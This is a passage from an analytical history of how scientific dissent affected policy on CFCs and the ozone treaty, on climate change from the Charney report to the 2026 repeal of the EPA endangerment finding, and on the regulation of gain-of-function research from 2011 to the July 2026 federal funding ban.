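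By May the argument about the hole was over. Zurer reported from a conference in Colorado, in *Studies on Ozone Destruction Expand Beyond Antarctic*, that scientists who had insisted on natural causes a year earlier now accepted the chemical explanation. The cause lay in the gap that Molina and Rowland had noted in 1974. Clouds form in the stratosphere in the extreme cold of the Antarctic winter, and reactions on their particles turn chlorine nitrate and hydrogen chloride into active chlorine. Ozone then disappears within weeks of the sun's return. Zurer also notes that, in hindsight, the 1986 expedition had already gathered all the key data. Many sceptics changed their minds only after seeing the much larger body of evidence from 1987.

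### Why the doubts did not stop the treaty

Fewer than six large companies made most of the world's CFCs, so negotiators needed the cooperation of only a few firms. Those firms could also gain from regulation. Ordinary CFCs had become cheap commodities with thin profits, and the American aerosol ban had left factories with too much capacity. Maxwell and Briscoe report that companies expected to sell the substitutes for 5 to 10 times as much. Customers would have no reason to pay that while CFCs were available, so the market for substitutes depended on regulation. Buyers had little reason to oppose regulation, because CFCs accounted for only a small part of a refrigerator's price.

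DuPont also preferred a treaty to a strict American law that would not bind its foreign competitors. Such a law was a real possibility, since senators introduced bills in 1987 to restrict CFCs in the United States.

Trade rules gave governments a reason to join. Within a year of the treaty taking effect, members had to stop importing CFCs from non-members, and they later had to restrict products containing them. A country that stayed out could keep making CFCs, but it would lose more export markets as more countries joined. Once enough countries had joined, membership was in a government's economic interest even if it doubted the science. The nuclear test ban had offered no such incentive, and secret tests were harder to detect than CFC production at a few large chemical plants.

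The protocol also required governments to reassess the science at least every four years. A sceptical government could therefore accept moderate cuts without accepting the most alarming forecasts, and supporters could hope for deeper cuts later. According to a UN official whom Zurer quotes, chlorine in the atmosphere would still have roughly doubled under the original cuts, and the hole would have remained. In London in 1990 governments went further and agreed to end CFC production by 2000, and rich countries promised money to help poorer ones switch.

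### Experts or profits

Political scientists disagree about what produced the treaty. Haas (1992), in *Banning chlorofluorocarbons*, credits an "epistemic community", a network of experts in several countries who shared an understanding of the problem and a commitment to solving it. Drawing on official files and more than 35 interviews, he argues that its members supplied governments and companies with information and won over the two most important actors, the United States and DuPont, after which other governments and firms had to adapt.

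The network included some of the people it supposedly influenced. UCLouvain's *The epistemic community for the protection of the ozone layer* lists Rowland, Molina, Farman and Watson as members, along with Benedick and his superior at the State Department, John Negroponte. If the officials who set American policy belonged to the network, that policy is weaker evidence that the network persuaded the government.

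Maxwell and Briscoe put more weight on DuPont's search for profit, though they think scientific knowledge and political pressure were also necessary. Falkner (2005), in *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*, similarly stresses the power that companies had because they controlled the technology. Profit explains why DuPont could accept regulation, but it does not explain the timing well. CFCs had earned little since the late 1970s, and the company had identified possible substitutes by 1980, yet it resisted further controls until 1986. European manufacturers had similar long-term interests and resisted for longer. Between 1980 and 1986, CFC use grew, the ozone hole was discovered, and new American rules became a threat. DuPont's own scientists interpreted the growth in CFC use for its managers. Expert advice and profit together explain DuPont's change of policy better than either does alone,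 because the experts gave the company a reason to reconsider and the prospect of selling substitutes made the new policy attractive.

### Delay before 1985

Officials knew of the dissent throughout. In 1978 American regulators did not rely on it, because Congress had given them a legal standard that did not require proof. Its effect from 1980 to 1985 is less clear. The EPA's broader proposal made no progress while predicted ozone losses were falling, which suggests that scientific doubt contributed to the delay. But the influential doubt came from the Academy's own panels, not from Scorer or Lovelock, and the Reagan administration opposed new regulation anyway. European governments relied on their manufacturers' claims and would probably have protected those companies even without any independent dissenter.

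Dissent did not block the 1987 treaty or visibly delay it. The EPA had wanted to phase out CFCs completely within about a decade, but the treaty required only a 50 percent cut. Commercial bargaining, especially with the Europeans, explains the smaller cut better than scientific argument does.

Lovelock was right in 1980 that the evidence was uncertain and that a forecast of 16.5 percent might not last. But in arguing for waiting, he and DuPont both assumed that any damage would come slowly enough for scientists to see it and respond, and over Antarctica it came too quickly. According to Benedick, chlorine there had more than tripled from its natural level without visible effect, and ozone collapsed once chlorine passed about two parts per billion. By the time Farman's team published, the atmosphere already held more than that, and CFCs released decades earlier were still rising through the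 atmosphere.

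## Climate change: a small group of dissenters and four decades of policy

A handful of companies made most of the world's CFCs, but almost everyone who drives a car, heats a house or buys steel adds carbon dioxide to the air. Limits on carbon dioxide therefore threatened far more people's incomes than the ozone treaty did, and most of those people could see the threat without hearing about it from a scientist. A few scientists also opposed the limits, including some of the most decorated in the United States. Their influence is hard to separate from that of the coal companies, carmakers and senators on the same side.

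### What scientists agreed on by 1979

In July 1979 nine scientists led by the meteorologist Jule Charney met for five days at Woods Hole, Massachusetts, to answer a question from the White House about how well anyone could predict the effect of rising carbon dioxide on the climate. Charney, Arakawa and colleagues began *Carbon Dioxide and Climate* (1979) with well-tested physics. Carbon dioxide absorbs heat radiating from the ground, and doubling the amount in the air would add about 4 watts of heating per square metre of the Earth's surface. Warmer air also holds more water vapour, which absorbs still more heat. Clouds might offset part of the warming, but the group found nothing that could cancel it.

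They estimated that doubling the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere would most probably cause about 3°C of warming, give or take 1.5°C. This figure is now called climate sensitivity. In 2021 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that reviews the research, also settled on 3°C, with a likely range of 2.5 to 4°C.

Charney's group suspected that the oceans would absorb heat and delay the warming of the air for decades, so people might get no clear warning until a large change was inevitable. Verner Suomi, who wrote the foreword, warned that a "wait-and-see policy may mean waiting until it is too late". The group did not try to estimate how much harm the warming would do. The outsiders it consulted included Richard Lindzen, then at Harvard, who later became the most capable of the dissenters.

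### The Nierenberg report of 1983

Congress also wanted to know about the harm, partly because it was about to subsidise liquid fuel made from coal. It asked the National Academy of Sciences to study the economic and social effects. The Academy gave the job to a committee led by William Nierenberg, a physicist who directed the Scripps Institution of Oceanography in California.

The Carbon Dioxide Assessment Committee published *Changing Climate* in October 1983. According to its abstract, the committee compared the risks of warming with the costs and benefits of acting, with other risks and with other ways of reducing the danger. This made warming a question of priorities. The committee expected carbon dioxide to double around 2070, decades later than in many earlier forecasts, and the sea to rise about 70 centimetres in a century. Nierenberg described the mood as "concern, but not panic",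 and the committee recommended more research but no early change in energy policy.

Historians disagree about how the committee reached this conclusion. Naomi Oreskes, Erik Conway and Matthew Shindell argued in 2008 that scientists had been moving towards a consensus for action, and that Nierenberg wrote the summary to play down the physical scientists' worries and favour the committee's two economists. Oreskes and Conway brought this account to a much larger audience in *Merchants of Doubt* (2010), a history of scientists who fought regulation of tobacco, CFCs and carbon dioxide. They also cite a sharp review of the draft by the physicist Alvin Weinberg, who thought the committee was telling readers to calm down.

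Nierenberg, Tschinkel and Tschinkel went through the committee's minutes and letters and rejected almost all of this in *Early Climate Change Consensus at the National Academy* (2010). They found that Jesse Ausubel, a staff member, had written most of the summary. The committee included economists because Congress had asked for the economics, not because the chairman had contrived it. The remark that warming might fall in the lower part of the range came from a panel of climate scientists. More than 20 reviewers commented on the draft, and the only outside reviewer besides Weinberg who objected strongly complained that the committee had not done enough to calm people down. John Perry, the committee's executive secretary, told Oreskes that he would never have let the report go forward over a member's explicit objection.

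One of these defenders is Nierenberg's son, and they could not find the committee's replies to the reviewers. Still, their argument about 1983 is the stronger one. Two days before *Changing Climate* appeared, EPA analysts issued a much more alarming forecast of more than 5°C of warming by 2100. Even they concluded that only a ban on coal and shale oil would help much, and that such a ban was politically and economically impossible. The Reagan administration used the Academy's report to dismiss the EPA's, which supports Oreskes and Conway's view that the Academy's report was politically useful. But Nierenberg was not dissenting in 1983, because as chairman he reported what his committee believed. He became a dissenter a few years later.

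### The Marshall Institute

In 1984 Nierenberg, Robert Jastrow and Frederick Seitz founded the George C. Marshall Institute in Washington to defend President Reagan's missile defence programme. Jastrow had been the founding director of NASA's Goddard Institute for Space Studies, and Seitz had been president of the National Academy of Sciences. By the end of the decade they had turned to climate change. In *What Happened to the Greenhouse Effect?*, Jastrow (1992) explained that the subject fitted the institute's interest in technical questions that affect policy. Oreskes and Conway think the three men, all committed anti-communists, saw environmental regulation as a step towards socialism.

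The dissenters also had financial ties, though the record doesn't suggest that these created their opinions. In its early years, the institute received most of its support from conservative foundations. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group on the other side, later counted $630,000 from ExxonMobil between 1998 and 2005, well after the institute had taken its position. Seitz had spent years directing a medical research programme for the tobacco company R.J. Reynolds. Unlike Robert Kehoe, whose laboratory supplied most of the data on lead, none of the dissenters controlled the evidence on climate.

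Jastrow, Seitz and Nierenberg made their strongest argument in a short 1989 report that no journal had refereed. The Earth had warmed by about half a degree in a century, but much of the warming came before 1940, while most of the carbon dioxide was emitted afterwards, and the temperature fell slightly between 1940 and the 1970s. They proposed that the sun had caused most of the change, and that a less active sun in the next century might offset much of the greenhouse warming.

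The mismatch in timing was real, and climate scientists now attribute much of the mid-century pause to sulphate particles from burning coal and oil, which reflect sunlight. Later observations did not support the prediction about the sun. Solar output has not risen since about 1980, and the sunspot cycle that began in 2008 was the weakest in a century, yet the planet kept getting hotter. The upper atmosphere has also cooled, as expected if greenhouse gases are trapping heat below, whereas a brighter sun would have warmed it.

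### Singer and Lindzen

Fred Singer, a physicist who had been the first director of the US weather satellite service, relied on satellite temperature data. John Christy and Roy Spencer of the University of Alabama in Huntsville calculated the temperature of the lower atmosphere from the microwaves it emitted, which satellites had measured since 1979. Through the mid-1990s their record showed slight cooling, while thermometers on the ground showed warming. Singer argued that the satellite record was more trustworthy because it covered the whole globe and was not affected by heat from growing cities.

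This was a serious objection, and it took about ten years to answer. In 1998 Frank Wentz and Matthias Schabel showed that the satellites had been sinking in their orbits, which made the air look cooler than it was. In 2005 Wentz and Carl Mears found another error, in the correction for the changing time of day at which the satellites passed overhead. Christy and Spencer acknowledged the error. A 2006 federal review, which Christy helped write, concluded that the large global discrepancy no longer existed. Christy and Spencer's own record now shows warming of roughly 0.15°C a decade. Christy still makes a narrower point, which the IPCC accepts, that most models show the air high above the tropics warming faster than instruments have measured.

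The Heartland Institute, a free-market group, was paying Singer $5,000 a month in 2012, according to budget documents that leaked that year.

Lindzen, by then at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and a member of the National Academy, accepted that carbon dioxide warms the planet but thought climate sensitivity was far lower than 3°C. In 2001 he and two NASA colleagues reported that the area of high, thin cloud over the western Pacific shrank by about 22 percent for each degree that the sea surface warmed. Such clouds trap heat, so the researchers proposed that the cloud cover would open like the iris of an eye as the ocean warmed, letting more heat escape. They calculated that this might more than cancel the amplifying effects in the most sensitive climate models.

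Within a year, other groups looked for the effect in different satellite data and found it weak, absent or reversed. In 2021 the IPCC judged that shrinking high cloud probably does offset some warming, with low confidence in the amount, but it was confident that clouds as a whole make warming worse. Lindzen had identified a real gap in the models but greatly overestimated the size of the missing effect.

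Lindzen's funding is less well documented than his science. The journalist Ross Gelbspan reported in 1995 that he charged oil and coal interests $2,500 a day for consulting. Such payments may be a reason to check his work more carefully, but the other groups refuted the strong version of his idea by measuring clouds.

### How many scientists disagreed

Oreskes observes that scientists do not vote on disputed questions, so outsiders need another way to learn what they think. In 2004 she read 928 journal abstracts from 1993 to 2003, found by searching for "global climate change". Three-quarters accepted, explicitly or implicitly, that humans were causing recent warming. The rest dealt with methods or the distant past and took no position, and none disagreed. The search could easily have missed sceptics who worked on clouds or the sun and never used that phrase.

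Peter Doran and Maggie Zimmerman surveyed earth scientists in 2009. Of the more than 3,000 who replied, 82 percent thought human activity was a significant cause of changing temperatures. Of the 77 who specialised in climate and published mainly on it, 75 agreed, which is the source of one of the well-known 97 percent figures. That figure rests on a very small group, and Lindzen's critics and perhaps even some of his supporters could accept the word "significant".

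In the most quoted study of the scientific consensus, published in 2013, John Cook and colleagues had volunteers classify 11,944 abstracts from two decades. About two-thirds took no position on the cause of warming. Of those that did, 97.1 percent endorsed human causation. The team also asked scientists to rate their own papers and got nearly the same result. The economist Richard Tol objected that the volunteers were inconsistent and the sample unrepresentative, though he agreed that the literature overwhelmingly supports a human cause. David Legates and colleagues correctly pointed out that only 41 of the abstracts explicitly stated that humans had caused most of the recent warming, but a paper on coral, for example, would rarely restate that in its abstract.

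Measured agreement is lower when the question is stricter. When Bart Verheggen and colleagues surveyed climate researchers in 2012, about 90 percent of those with more than ten papers on the subject agreed that greenhouse gases were the dominant cause of recent warming. In 2021 Mark Lynas and colleagues found only four sceptical papers in a random sample of 3,000.

By any of these estimates the dissent was small, but it looked larger to people outside the field. In 1998 Seitz sent thousands of Americans a petition against the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty that set binding emission limits for rich countries. He enclosed an article formatted like one from the Academy's journal, and the Academy publicly disowned it. More than 31,000 people eventually signed the petition. Signers needed only a degree in a scientific or technical subject, and 39 listed their field as climatology. Such lists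 matter because people's support for a policy depends partly on how much they think experts agree.

None of these studies measures agreement about policy. A scientist could belong to the 97 percent and still think Kyoto a bad treaty.

### Washington, 1989–2001

In his 1988 campaign, George H. W. Bush promised to fight the greenhouse effect with "the White House effect". His chief of staff, John Sununu, an engineer with a doctorate from MIT, distrusted the climate models and took up the subject himself. Nierenberg briefed White House staff on the Marshall Institute's report, and Leslie Roberts wrote in *Science* in November 1989 that the report was said to be having a major influence there.

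Sununu also used mainstream work. In *Correspondence Warren Washington to D Allan Bromley* (1989), the climate modeller Warren Washington told the president's science adviser that Sununu had referred in *Newsweek* to his new modelling research. Washington had sent a telegram offering more information, and the two men then discussed the research by telephone. So officials knew of the dissent, and at least one powerful official welcomed it.

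That same November, at a conference in Noordwijk, in the Netherlands, American officials helped block a commitment to freeze emissions by 2000. The case that the dissenters influenced policy is strongest here, because Sununu was directing policy and many other governments wanted the freeze. But the President's economists had a separate objection based on cost. In early 1990 they published estimates that cutting emissions by a fifth over the next century might cost between $800 billion and $3.6 trillion. Sununu left the White House in December 1991, but the administration still refused binding limits in the UN climate convention the following spring. This suggests that its position did not depend on him or on the scientists he preferred.

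The Senate's decision is easier to trace. On 25 July 1997, five months before governments agreed on the Kyoto Protocol, senators voted 95 to 0 for a resolution by Robert Byrd of West Virginia and Chuck Hagel of Nebraska. Their resolution was that the United States should not sign any climate treaty that bound rich countries without also setting limits for developing ones in the same period, or that would seriously harm the American economy. Senators knew about the scientific dispute, because Lindzen testified to one of their committees that summer, but the resolution did not rest on doubts about the science. John Kerry, who wanted a climate treaty, voted for it. Even if all the dissenters had changed their minds that June, a treaty that exempted China would probably have fallen far short of the 67 votes it needed.

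The Clinton administration signed the Kyoto Protocol but never sent it to the Senate. In March 2001 President George W. Bush rejected it in a letter to four senators. He repeated Senators Byrd and Hagel's two objections, the exemption of developing countries and the cost, and added a third, the "incomplete state of scientific knowledge". His administration then asked the National Academy of Sciences to review the science.

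The panel of 11 included Lindzen and Sherwood Rowland, the chemist who had warned about CFCs. In June it reported that human activity was increasing greenhouse gases, which were causing temperatures to rise, though it could not rule out that part of the change was natural. Lindzen complained in the *Wall Street Journal* that the press had exaggerated the panel's certainty. Bush did not reconsider the treaty. When an official gives scientific doubt as one reason for a decision and keeps the decision after experts have reduced that doubt, his other reasons were probably enough to justify it to him.

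Some of those reasons came from industry. According to State Department notes for a meeting that June with the Global Climate Coalition, a lobby of oil, coal and car companies, the group had some influence on the President's rejection of Kyoto. The Marshall Institute also had access. Files released from the White House environmental council include a paper in which the institute discussed the IPCC's 2001 assessment, but this does not show that anyone acted on it. In 2007 the institute was still telling Congress that nobody knew how much human activity was influencing the climate.

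The dissenters therefore had little to do with the refusal of Kyoto. They may have had more effect before the vote. Politicians who wanted to refuse could say that the science was unsettled, and voters who believed them had less reason to punish them. In a 2002 memorandum, the Republican adviser Frank Luntz told his party to keep stressing the lack of scientific certainty, because public opinion would shift if people thought the matter settled. Luntz evidently thought doubt helped his party, but nobody has shown how many votes it changed.

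### Five scientists and the endangerment finding

In 2007 the Supreme Court ruled in *Massachusetts v. EPA* that greenhouse gases count as air pollutants under the Clean Air Act. Two years later the EPA formally found that they endanger public health and welfare. This endangerment finding became the legal basis for federal limits on vehicle emissions and for most later climate regulation.

In 2025 Energy Secretary Chris Wright chose five known critics of mainstream climate science to write a review. They were Christy and Spencer, who maintain the satellite record; Judith Curry, a climatologist formerly at Georgia Tech; Steven Koonin, a physicist who served in President Obama's Energy Department; and Ross McKitrick, a Canadian economist. They accepted that carbon dioxide warms the planet, but argued that models exaggerate the warming, that most kinds of extreme weather in the United States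 show no long-term trend, and that American emission cuts would have too small an effect on the climate to detect.

The Energy Department released the review on 29 July, the day the EPA announced its proposal to repeal the finding. *The Legal Case Against the EPA's Rescission of the Endangerment Finding* describes the five scientists' review as the main support for the proposal. Relying on the review, the EPA contended that there was too little reliable information to conclude that emissions from new vehicles contribute to a danger.

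In a reply of over 400 pages, more than 85 scientists accused the five of selecting evidence and misreading other people's papers. In September a National Academies committee concluded that the EPA had been right in 2009, that the evidence was now stronger, and that the evidence of harm from greenhouse gases was "beyond scientific dispute".

The EPA received over 570,000 comments, according to JD Supra's *9 Questions About EPA's Rescission of the 2009 Endangerment Finding*. By the time it published the final rule on 18 February 2026, it had largely given up the scientific argument and relied mainly on the legal argument that the Clean Air Act does not authorise it to regulate vehicles because of global climate change. *Eliminating the Foundation* (2026), from Harvard's environmental law programme, examines how far this reasoning conflicts with the Supreme Court's 2007 decision. The EPA also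 argued that limits on vehicle emissions were futile. According to Taft's *EPA Withdraws Endangerment Finding, Rescinds Vehicle GHG Emission Standards*, the agency used climate modelling to conclude that even ending all greenhouse gas emissions from American vehicles would barely change global temperature.

The courts are now considering whether the five scientists influenced the final rule. Opponents of the repeal told the judges in July that the EPA had first based its futility argument on the scientists' draft, then "purported to eschew reliance on that report" and substituted an analysis that the public had never seen. *D.C. Circuit Endangerment Finding Litigation* (Menton, 2026), a blog post in favour of the repeal, reproduces the passage and mentions that a federal court had found that the group broke transparency laws.

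The order of events suggests that the administration did not need the report. President Trump signed an order on his first day in office, 20 January 2025, telling the EPA to reconsider the finding, and the agency announced in March that it would. The five scientists began work in April. Their report gave the administration a scientific argument for something it had already set out to do, and the EPA dropped most of that argument after other scientists answered it. The legal argument also had a practical advantage. A later government could reverse a scientific judgement by citing the Academies, but if the Supreme Court agrees that the EPA lacks the power, only Congress can restore it.

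The repeal took effect on 20 April 2026 and ended all federal greenhouse gas limits on vehicles, as Davis Polk and other law firms told their clients. A coalition of health and environmental groups had challenged it in the federal appeals court in Washington on the day it was published, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's summary of the case, *American Public Health Association v. EPA*. A group of 24 states followed in March, according to Harvard EELP, and in April both groups also asked the EPA to reconsider because it had relied on analyses done after the comment period closed.

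The court has moved slowly. Menton (2026), in *Endangerment Finding Litigation Update*, reports that on 22 April the judges set deadlines for preliminary motions but declined to schedule the main arguments. In late July many of the challengers asked the court to pause the case for 30 days so that the EPA could redo its analysis. By 15 August the court had still not scheduled briefs on the merits, according to *D.C. Circuit Endangerment Finding Litigation* (2026), a post on Watts Up With That?, a blog hostile to climate regulation. Opponents of the challenge suspect the challengers of delaying the case until a new president takes office in 2029.

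### Places that heard the same dissent

In March 2007 the British broadcaster Channel 4 showed *The Great Global Warming Swindle*, a film featuring the American dissenters Lindzen, Singer and Christy, to about 2.5 million viewers. In October 2008 the House of Commons passed the Climate Change Act by 463 votes to 3, committing the country to cut emissions by 80 percent by 2050. A year later the former finance minister Nigel Lawson founded a think tank to oppose such policies, with Lindzen among its advisers. Parliament nevertheless tightened the target to net zero in 2019. British emissions are now about half what they were in 1990.

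Britain had less to lose, since its coal industry had mostly closed for other reasons. Its main parties also competed in those years to look greener. The parties' agreement has since broken down. In 2025 the Conservatives promised to repeal the Act, citing cost, much as Byrd and Hagel had.

Fossil fuel wealth also explains only part of the difference between countries' climate policies. Norway, a large oil exporter, has taxed carbon dioxide since 1991. Australia, a large coal exporter, refused to ratify the Kyoto Protocol until 2007. It introduced a carbon price in 2012 and repealed it two years later.

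California may be the most useful comparison, because its residents read the same newspapers and heard the same experts as other Americans. In 2006 its Republican governor, Arnold Schwarzenegger, signed a law to bring the state's emissions back to their 1990 level by 2020, and the state met that target about four years early. California has almost no coal, and the law needed only a simple majority of legislators, while a treaty needed two-thirds of the Senate, in which coal-producing West Virginia has as many votes as California.

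## Gain-of-function research: two groups of experts and a changing rule, 2011–2026

Experts on dangerous microbes were divided much more evenly over gain-of-function research than experts were over climate policy, where a few dissenters opposed most of their field. Some of those who resisted new limits on gain-of-function research were running the disputed experiments themselves. The US government has rewritten its rule repeatedly since 2012, and in July 2026 it barred federal funding for the work it considers most dangerous.

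Gain-of-function research gives microbes new or stronger abilities. Much of it is uncontroversial, such as adapting a virus to grow well enough for vaccine production. The dispute concerns experiments that might make a dangerous pathogen spread more easily, cause worse disease or infect new kinds of host. Supporters want to learn which threatening strains might arise naturally, so that they can recognise them early and prepare vaccines. Critics fear that an altered microbe could escape from a laboratory, or that someone could copy the work to make a weapon.

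### The bird-flu papers of 2011

The H5N1 bird-flu virus had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely passed between people. In the autumn of 2011 Ron Fouchier of the Erasmus Medical Centre in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin each submitted a paper describing a form of bird flu that could spread through the air between mammals. If such a virus escaped and spread as easily among people, it might start a pandemic.

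The journals asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a committee that advises the US government, to review the papers. Nobody had ever withheld the results of a publicly funded project at such a late stage, according to *Reconsidering the need for gain-of-function research on enhanced potential pandemic pathogens*. The board at first recommended publishing the general finding without the details that would let others repeat the work. The World Health Organization then held a conference whose attendees, almost all influenza researchers, recommended publishing everything.

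In March 2012 the board reversed itself, unanimously for Kawaoka's paper and by a split vote for Fouchier's. The flu researchers' advice was only one reason. Imperiale and Casadevall (2015) recount in *A New Synthesis for Dual Use Research of Concern* that officials had told the board that cutting the details would trigger export controls, and that there was no practical way to share the details only with people who needed them. The board therefore had to choose between publishing the papers in full and not publishing them at all.

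In January 2012, Fouchier, Kawaoka and other influenza researchers announced a voluntary pause in this kind of work. It lasted about a year. Biologists had similarly halted some of their DNA experiments in 1974, but the influenza researchers paused only after doing the experiments that caused the alarm. They also decided for themselves when to resume, after officials had recommended stricter laboratory standards, and many critics were not satisfied.

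The government's first rule, also from March 2012, covered 15 microbes and toxins and seven types of experiment. It required researchers to assess risks and benefits but included no method for measuring either. The advisory board then did almost nothing for two years.

### Two statements in July 2014

In the summer of 2014, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which runs some of the most secure laboratories in the United States, disclosed that its staff had mishandled anthrax and H5N1. Other federal workers found forgotten vials of smallpox in a storeroom. None of these accidents involved a gain-of-function experiment, but they made it harder to argue that good laboratories don't make mistakes.

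On 14 July, the Cambridge Working Group (2014), made up of 18 scientists and other experts, called on researchers to stop creating "potential pandemic pathogens" until there had been a "quantitative, objective and credible assessment" of the risks and benefits and a comparison with safer methods. Its members included the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch (then at Harvard), the Stanford microbiologist David Relman and the Nobel laureate Richard Roberts. The group wrote that incidents with regulated pathogens were happening more than twice a week in American laboratories, and that new influenza strains had historically infected a quarter or more of humanity within two years.

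Two weeks later about three dozen researchers, among them Fouchier, Kawaoka and the Nobel laureates Peter Doherty and Harald zur Hausen, responded with *Scientists For Science* (2014). Paul Duprex, a microbiologist at Boston University, started the effort with two colleagues. He said they could either "keep our heads down" or explain the value of their work, according to CIDRAP's *Scientists voice support for research on dangerous pathogens*. The founders said they were confident that scientists could study dangerous pathogens safely, and that such research was essential for understanding, preventing and treating disease. They thought that well-run laboratories with trained staff were a better defence than limits on types of experiment.

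The Cambridge group wanted a modern version of the 1975 Asilomar conference. Scientists for Science replied that biologists had no rules in 1975, whereas safety committees and funding agencies now reviewed work on pathogens. Both groups were willing to meet. Scientists for Science suggested that a neutral body, such as the American Society for Microbiology, should organise the meeting, although critics might reasonably have doubted that a society of microbiologists was neutral.

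The two groups differed most over what to do while nobody could measure the risk. Scientists for Science argued that the results of basic research are often unexpected and take years to accumulate, which makes it hard to compare risks and benefits accurately. This is true, but it is equally a reason to doubt confident claims about the benefits. The Cambridge proposal would have kept experiments on hold until somebody solved this problem, while the other approach would have let them continue. The burden of proof therefore mattered as much as it had for leaded gasoline.

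No founder of Scientists for Science was among the original 18 Cambridge signatories. But some scientists signed both statements, according to Imperiale and Casadevall, who were among the 18 and thought the two positions "remarkably similar". The Cambridge text dealt only with the creation of potential pandemic pathogens, while the Scientists for Science text defended research on dangerous pathogens in general and never used the phrase "gain of function". A scientist could therefore consistently sign both, believing that the whole field was essential and that one small part of it should wait. But the two groups were further apart than Imperiale and Casadevall suggest, because only the Cambridge group wanted to stop that part.

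### Who signed which statement

Edelmann, Moody and Light (2017), in *Disparate foundations of scientists’ policy positions on contentious biomedical research*, studied why scientists signed one petition rather than the other. They matched the 378 names on the two petitions to 19,257 publications and used joint papers from before the dispute to identify past co-authors. They sorted the papers into eight specialties with a topic model, a statistical method that groups texts by the words they share. The researchers then estimated how likely a signatory was to support Scientists for Science rather than the Cambridge group, given their specialty and past co-authors. They adjusted for country, gender, degree, career length and number of publications.

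Specialty predicted support for the research better than co-authorship did. Virologists and immunologists, and to a lesser degree biochemists who study cells, were much more likely to sign for Scientists for Science. Having co-authors on that side made much less difference once the researchers accounted for specialty.

The pattern was reversed among the Cambridge signers, who came from a wider range of fields, including public health, evolutionary genetics and HIV medicine. Once the researchers accounted for how many of a person's co-authors had signed, specialty did little to predict whether that person signed. The number of co-authors who had signed remained a strong predictor throughout.

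Edelmann and colleagues suggest that people who know laboratory safety practices first-hand tend to trust them, while opponents shared a general worry about epidemics and recruited one another. Other explanations also fit the data. Virologists may have been defending their field, even though most signers had no direct stake in gain-of-function work. The founders of Scientists for Science wrote that they wanted to defend "the reputation of science in general, and microbiology in particular". Co-authors may also agree because like-minded people choose to work together. Edelmann and colleagues acknowledge that their study can't fully separate influence from similarity because it compares people at one point in time.

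Officials could not have settled the matter by counting signatures. Virologists knew more than epidemiologists about how well a laboratory contains a virus, but less about what would happen if containment failed. Neither group had much data on how often a modified virus would escape and spread.

### From a pause to case-by-case review

In October 2014, less than three months after Scientists for Science formed, the Obama administration stopped new federal funding for experiments expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous in certain ways. SARS and MERS are severe lung diseases caused by coronaviruses. The administration also asked the advisory board to recommend a permanent policy.

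The pause immediately affected researchers who did not think their work was part of the dispute. At a meeting that December, Ralph Baric of the University of North Carolina and other coronavirus researchers complained that they were doing nothing worrisome and had lost their funding only because of the kind of virus they studied, NPR (2014) reported. They had some success, and Francis Collins, then director of the NIH, later said that the agency had exempted ten of the 21 projects the pause had stopped.

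The government paid consultants for the formal assessment that the Cambridge group had wanted. In May 2016 the advisory board concluded that only a small subset of gain-of-function studies carried risks serious enough to need extra oversight. The funding pause ended in December 2017, when the Department of Health and Human Services issued rules for reviewing such studies one at a time before funding them. Klotz and Koblentz considered the principles reasonable but thought the review process could be stronger.

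Both sides got part of what they had asked for. The critics got a three-year halt to much of the federally funded work, an assessment, and an additional review. The defenders avoided a ban on any type of experiment, and the department sent only a handful of projects through the additional review in its first years.

### Covid-19 and the 2024 policy

The advisory board began discussing further reforms in January 2020, then put them aside so that its members could work on the pandemic. Its proposals came in January 2023. Zimmer and Mueller (2023) explain that Covid-19 strengthened the case for covering more viruses because it had killed only a tiny proportion of the people it infected. A review limited to highly lethal viruses could therefore miss one that kills millions by infecting so many people. In Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Clearer guidance needed for risky pathogen experiments*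 (2022), Lipsitch said that after Covid-19 it was "no longer abstract" to think about the damage a new virus could do.

The pandemic also gave the dispute a political side. The NIH had helped fund research in Wuhan, China, that modified bat viruses distantly related to the one that causes Covid-19. Some people believe the pandemic began with a laboratory accident or an engineered virus, while others think the evidence points to infected animals. Republicans in Congress made the NIH's funding of the Wuhan research a central complaint against the agency and Anthony Fauci, who had directed the institute responsible for most of its pathogen research.

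The Biden administration issued its policy in May 2024. According to Science's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024), the policy would require special review for more studies than before but was narrower than a 2023 proposal that had worried many scientists. For a time, both Lipsitch, the best-known advocate of regulation, and at least some of the researchers he wanted to regulate could accept the policy. Lipsitch gave it an A minus in an interview with Zimmer and Mueller (2024). He found it much clearer than the old guidance but regretted that the public would not get detailed information about risky projects.

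### The ban of July 2026

On 5 May 2025, the day before the 2024 policy was due to take effect, President Trump signed an executive order requiring agencies to suspend funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research and replace the policy within 120 days. Lipsitch cautiously supported the order, according to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, but other experts thought its wording was so vague that it could stop useful, low-risk studies.

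The first suspensions gave them some grounds for concern. Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese translation of a report in *Science*, reports 40 suspended NIH projects, about half of them on tuberculosis. Few experts think tuberculosis is likely to cause an explosive epidemic, because it spreads slowly and can be treated with antibiotics. Some of the other projects studied the antibodies that people make against deadly viruses and used no pathogens at all.

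The replacement took more than 14 months. The U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated 20 July and released eight days later, bars federal funding for research that seeks, achieves or has a "substantial risk" of achieving any of seven outcomes, if the result could seriously harm society:

- making a biological agent more harmful;
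- weakening immunity or the effect of a vaccine;
- making the agent resist treatment or escape detection;
- making it more stable or easier to spread;
- changing which hosts or tissues it infects;
- making people, animals or plants more susceptible to it;
- creating or reviving an eradicated or extinct agent.

Earlier rules relied partly on lists of named microbes, whereas the new rule can apply to any microbe. It exempts purely computational work, unless that work involves a foreign country or institution that the government has listed as a concern. Research that only "could potentially" lead to one of the seven outcomes can still be funded if a new independent board finds that it is not in the prohibited class. NIH director Jay Bhattacharya argued that funding agencies would no longer assess their own work.

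The difference between "substantial risk" and "could potentially" decides whether a project is banned or only reviewed, but the policy gives no numbers for either. A footnote also calls for weighing possible medical benefits against the harm, even for research in the prohibited class. Officials could use the footnote to approve a good deal of this research or could ignore it, depending on how strict they are.

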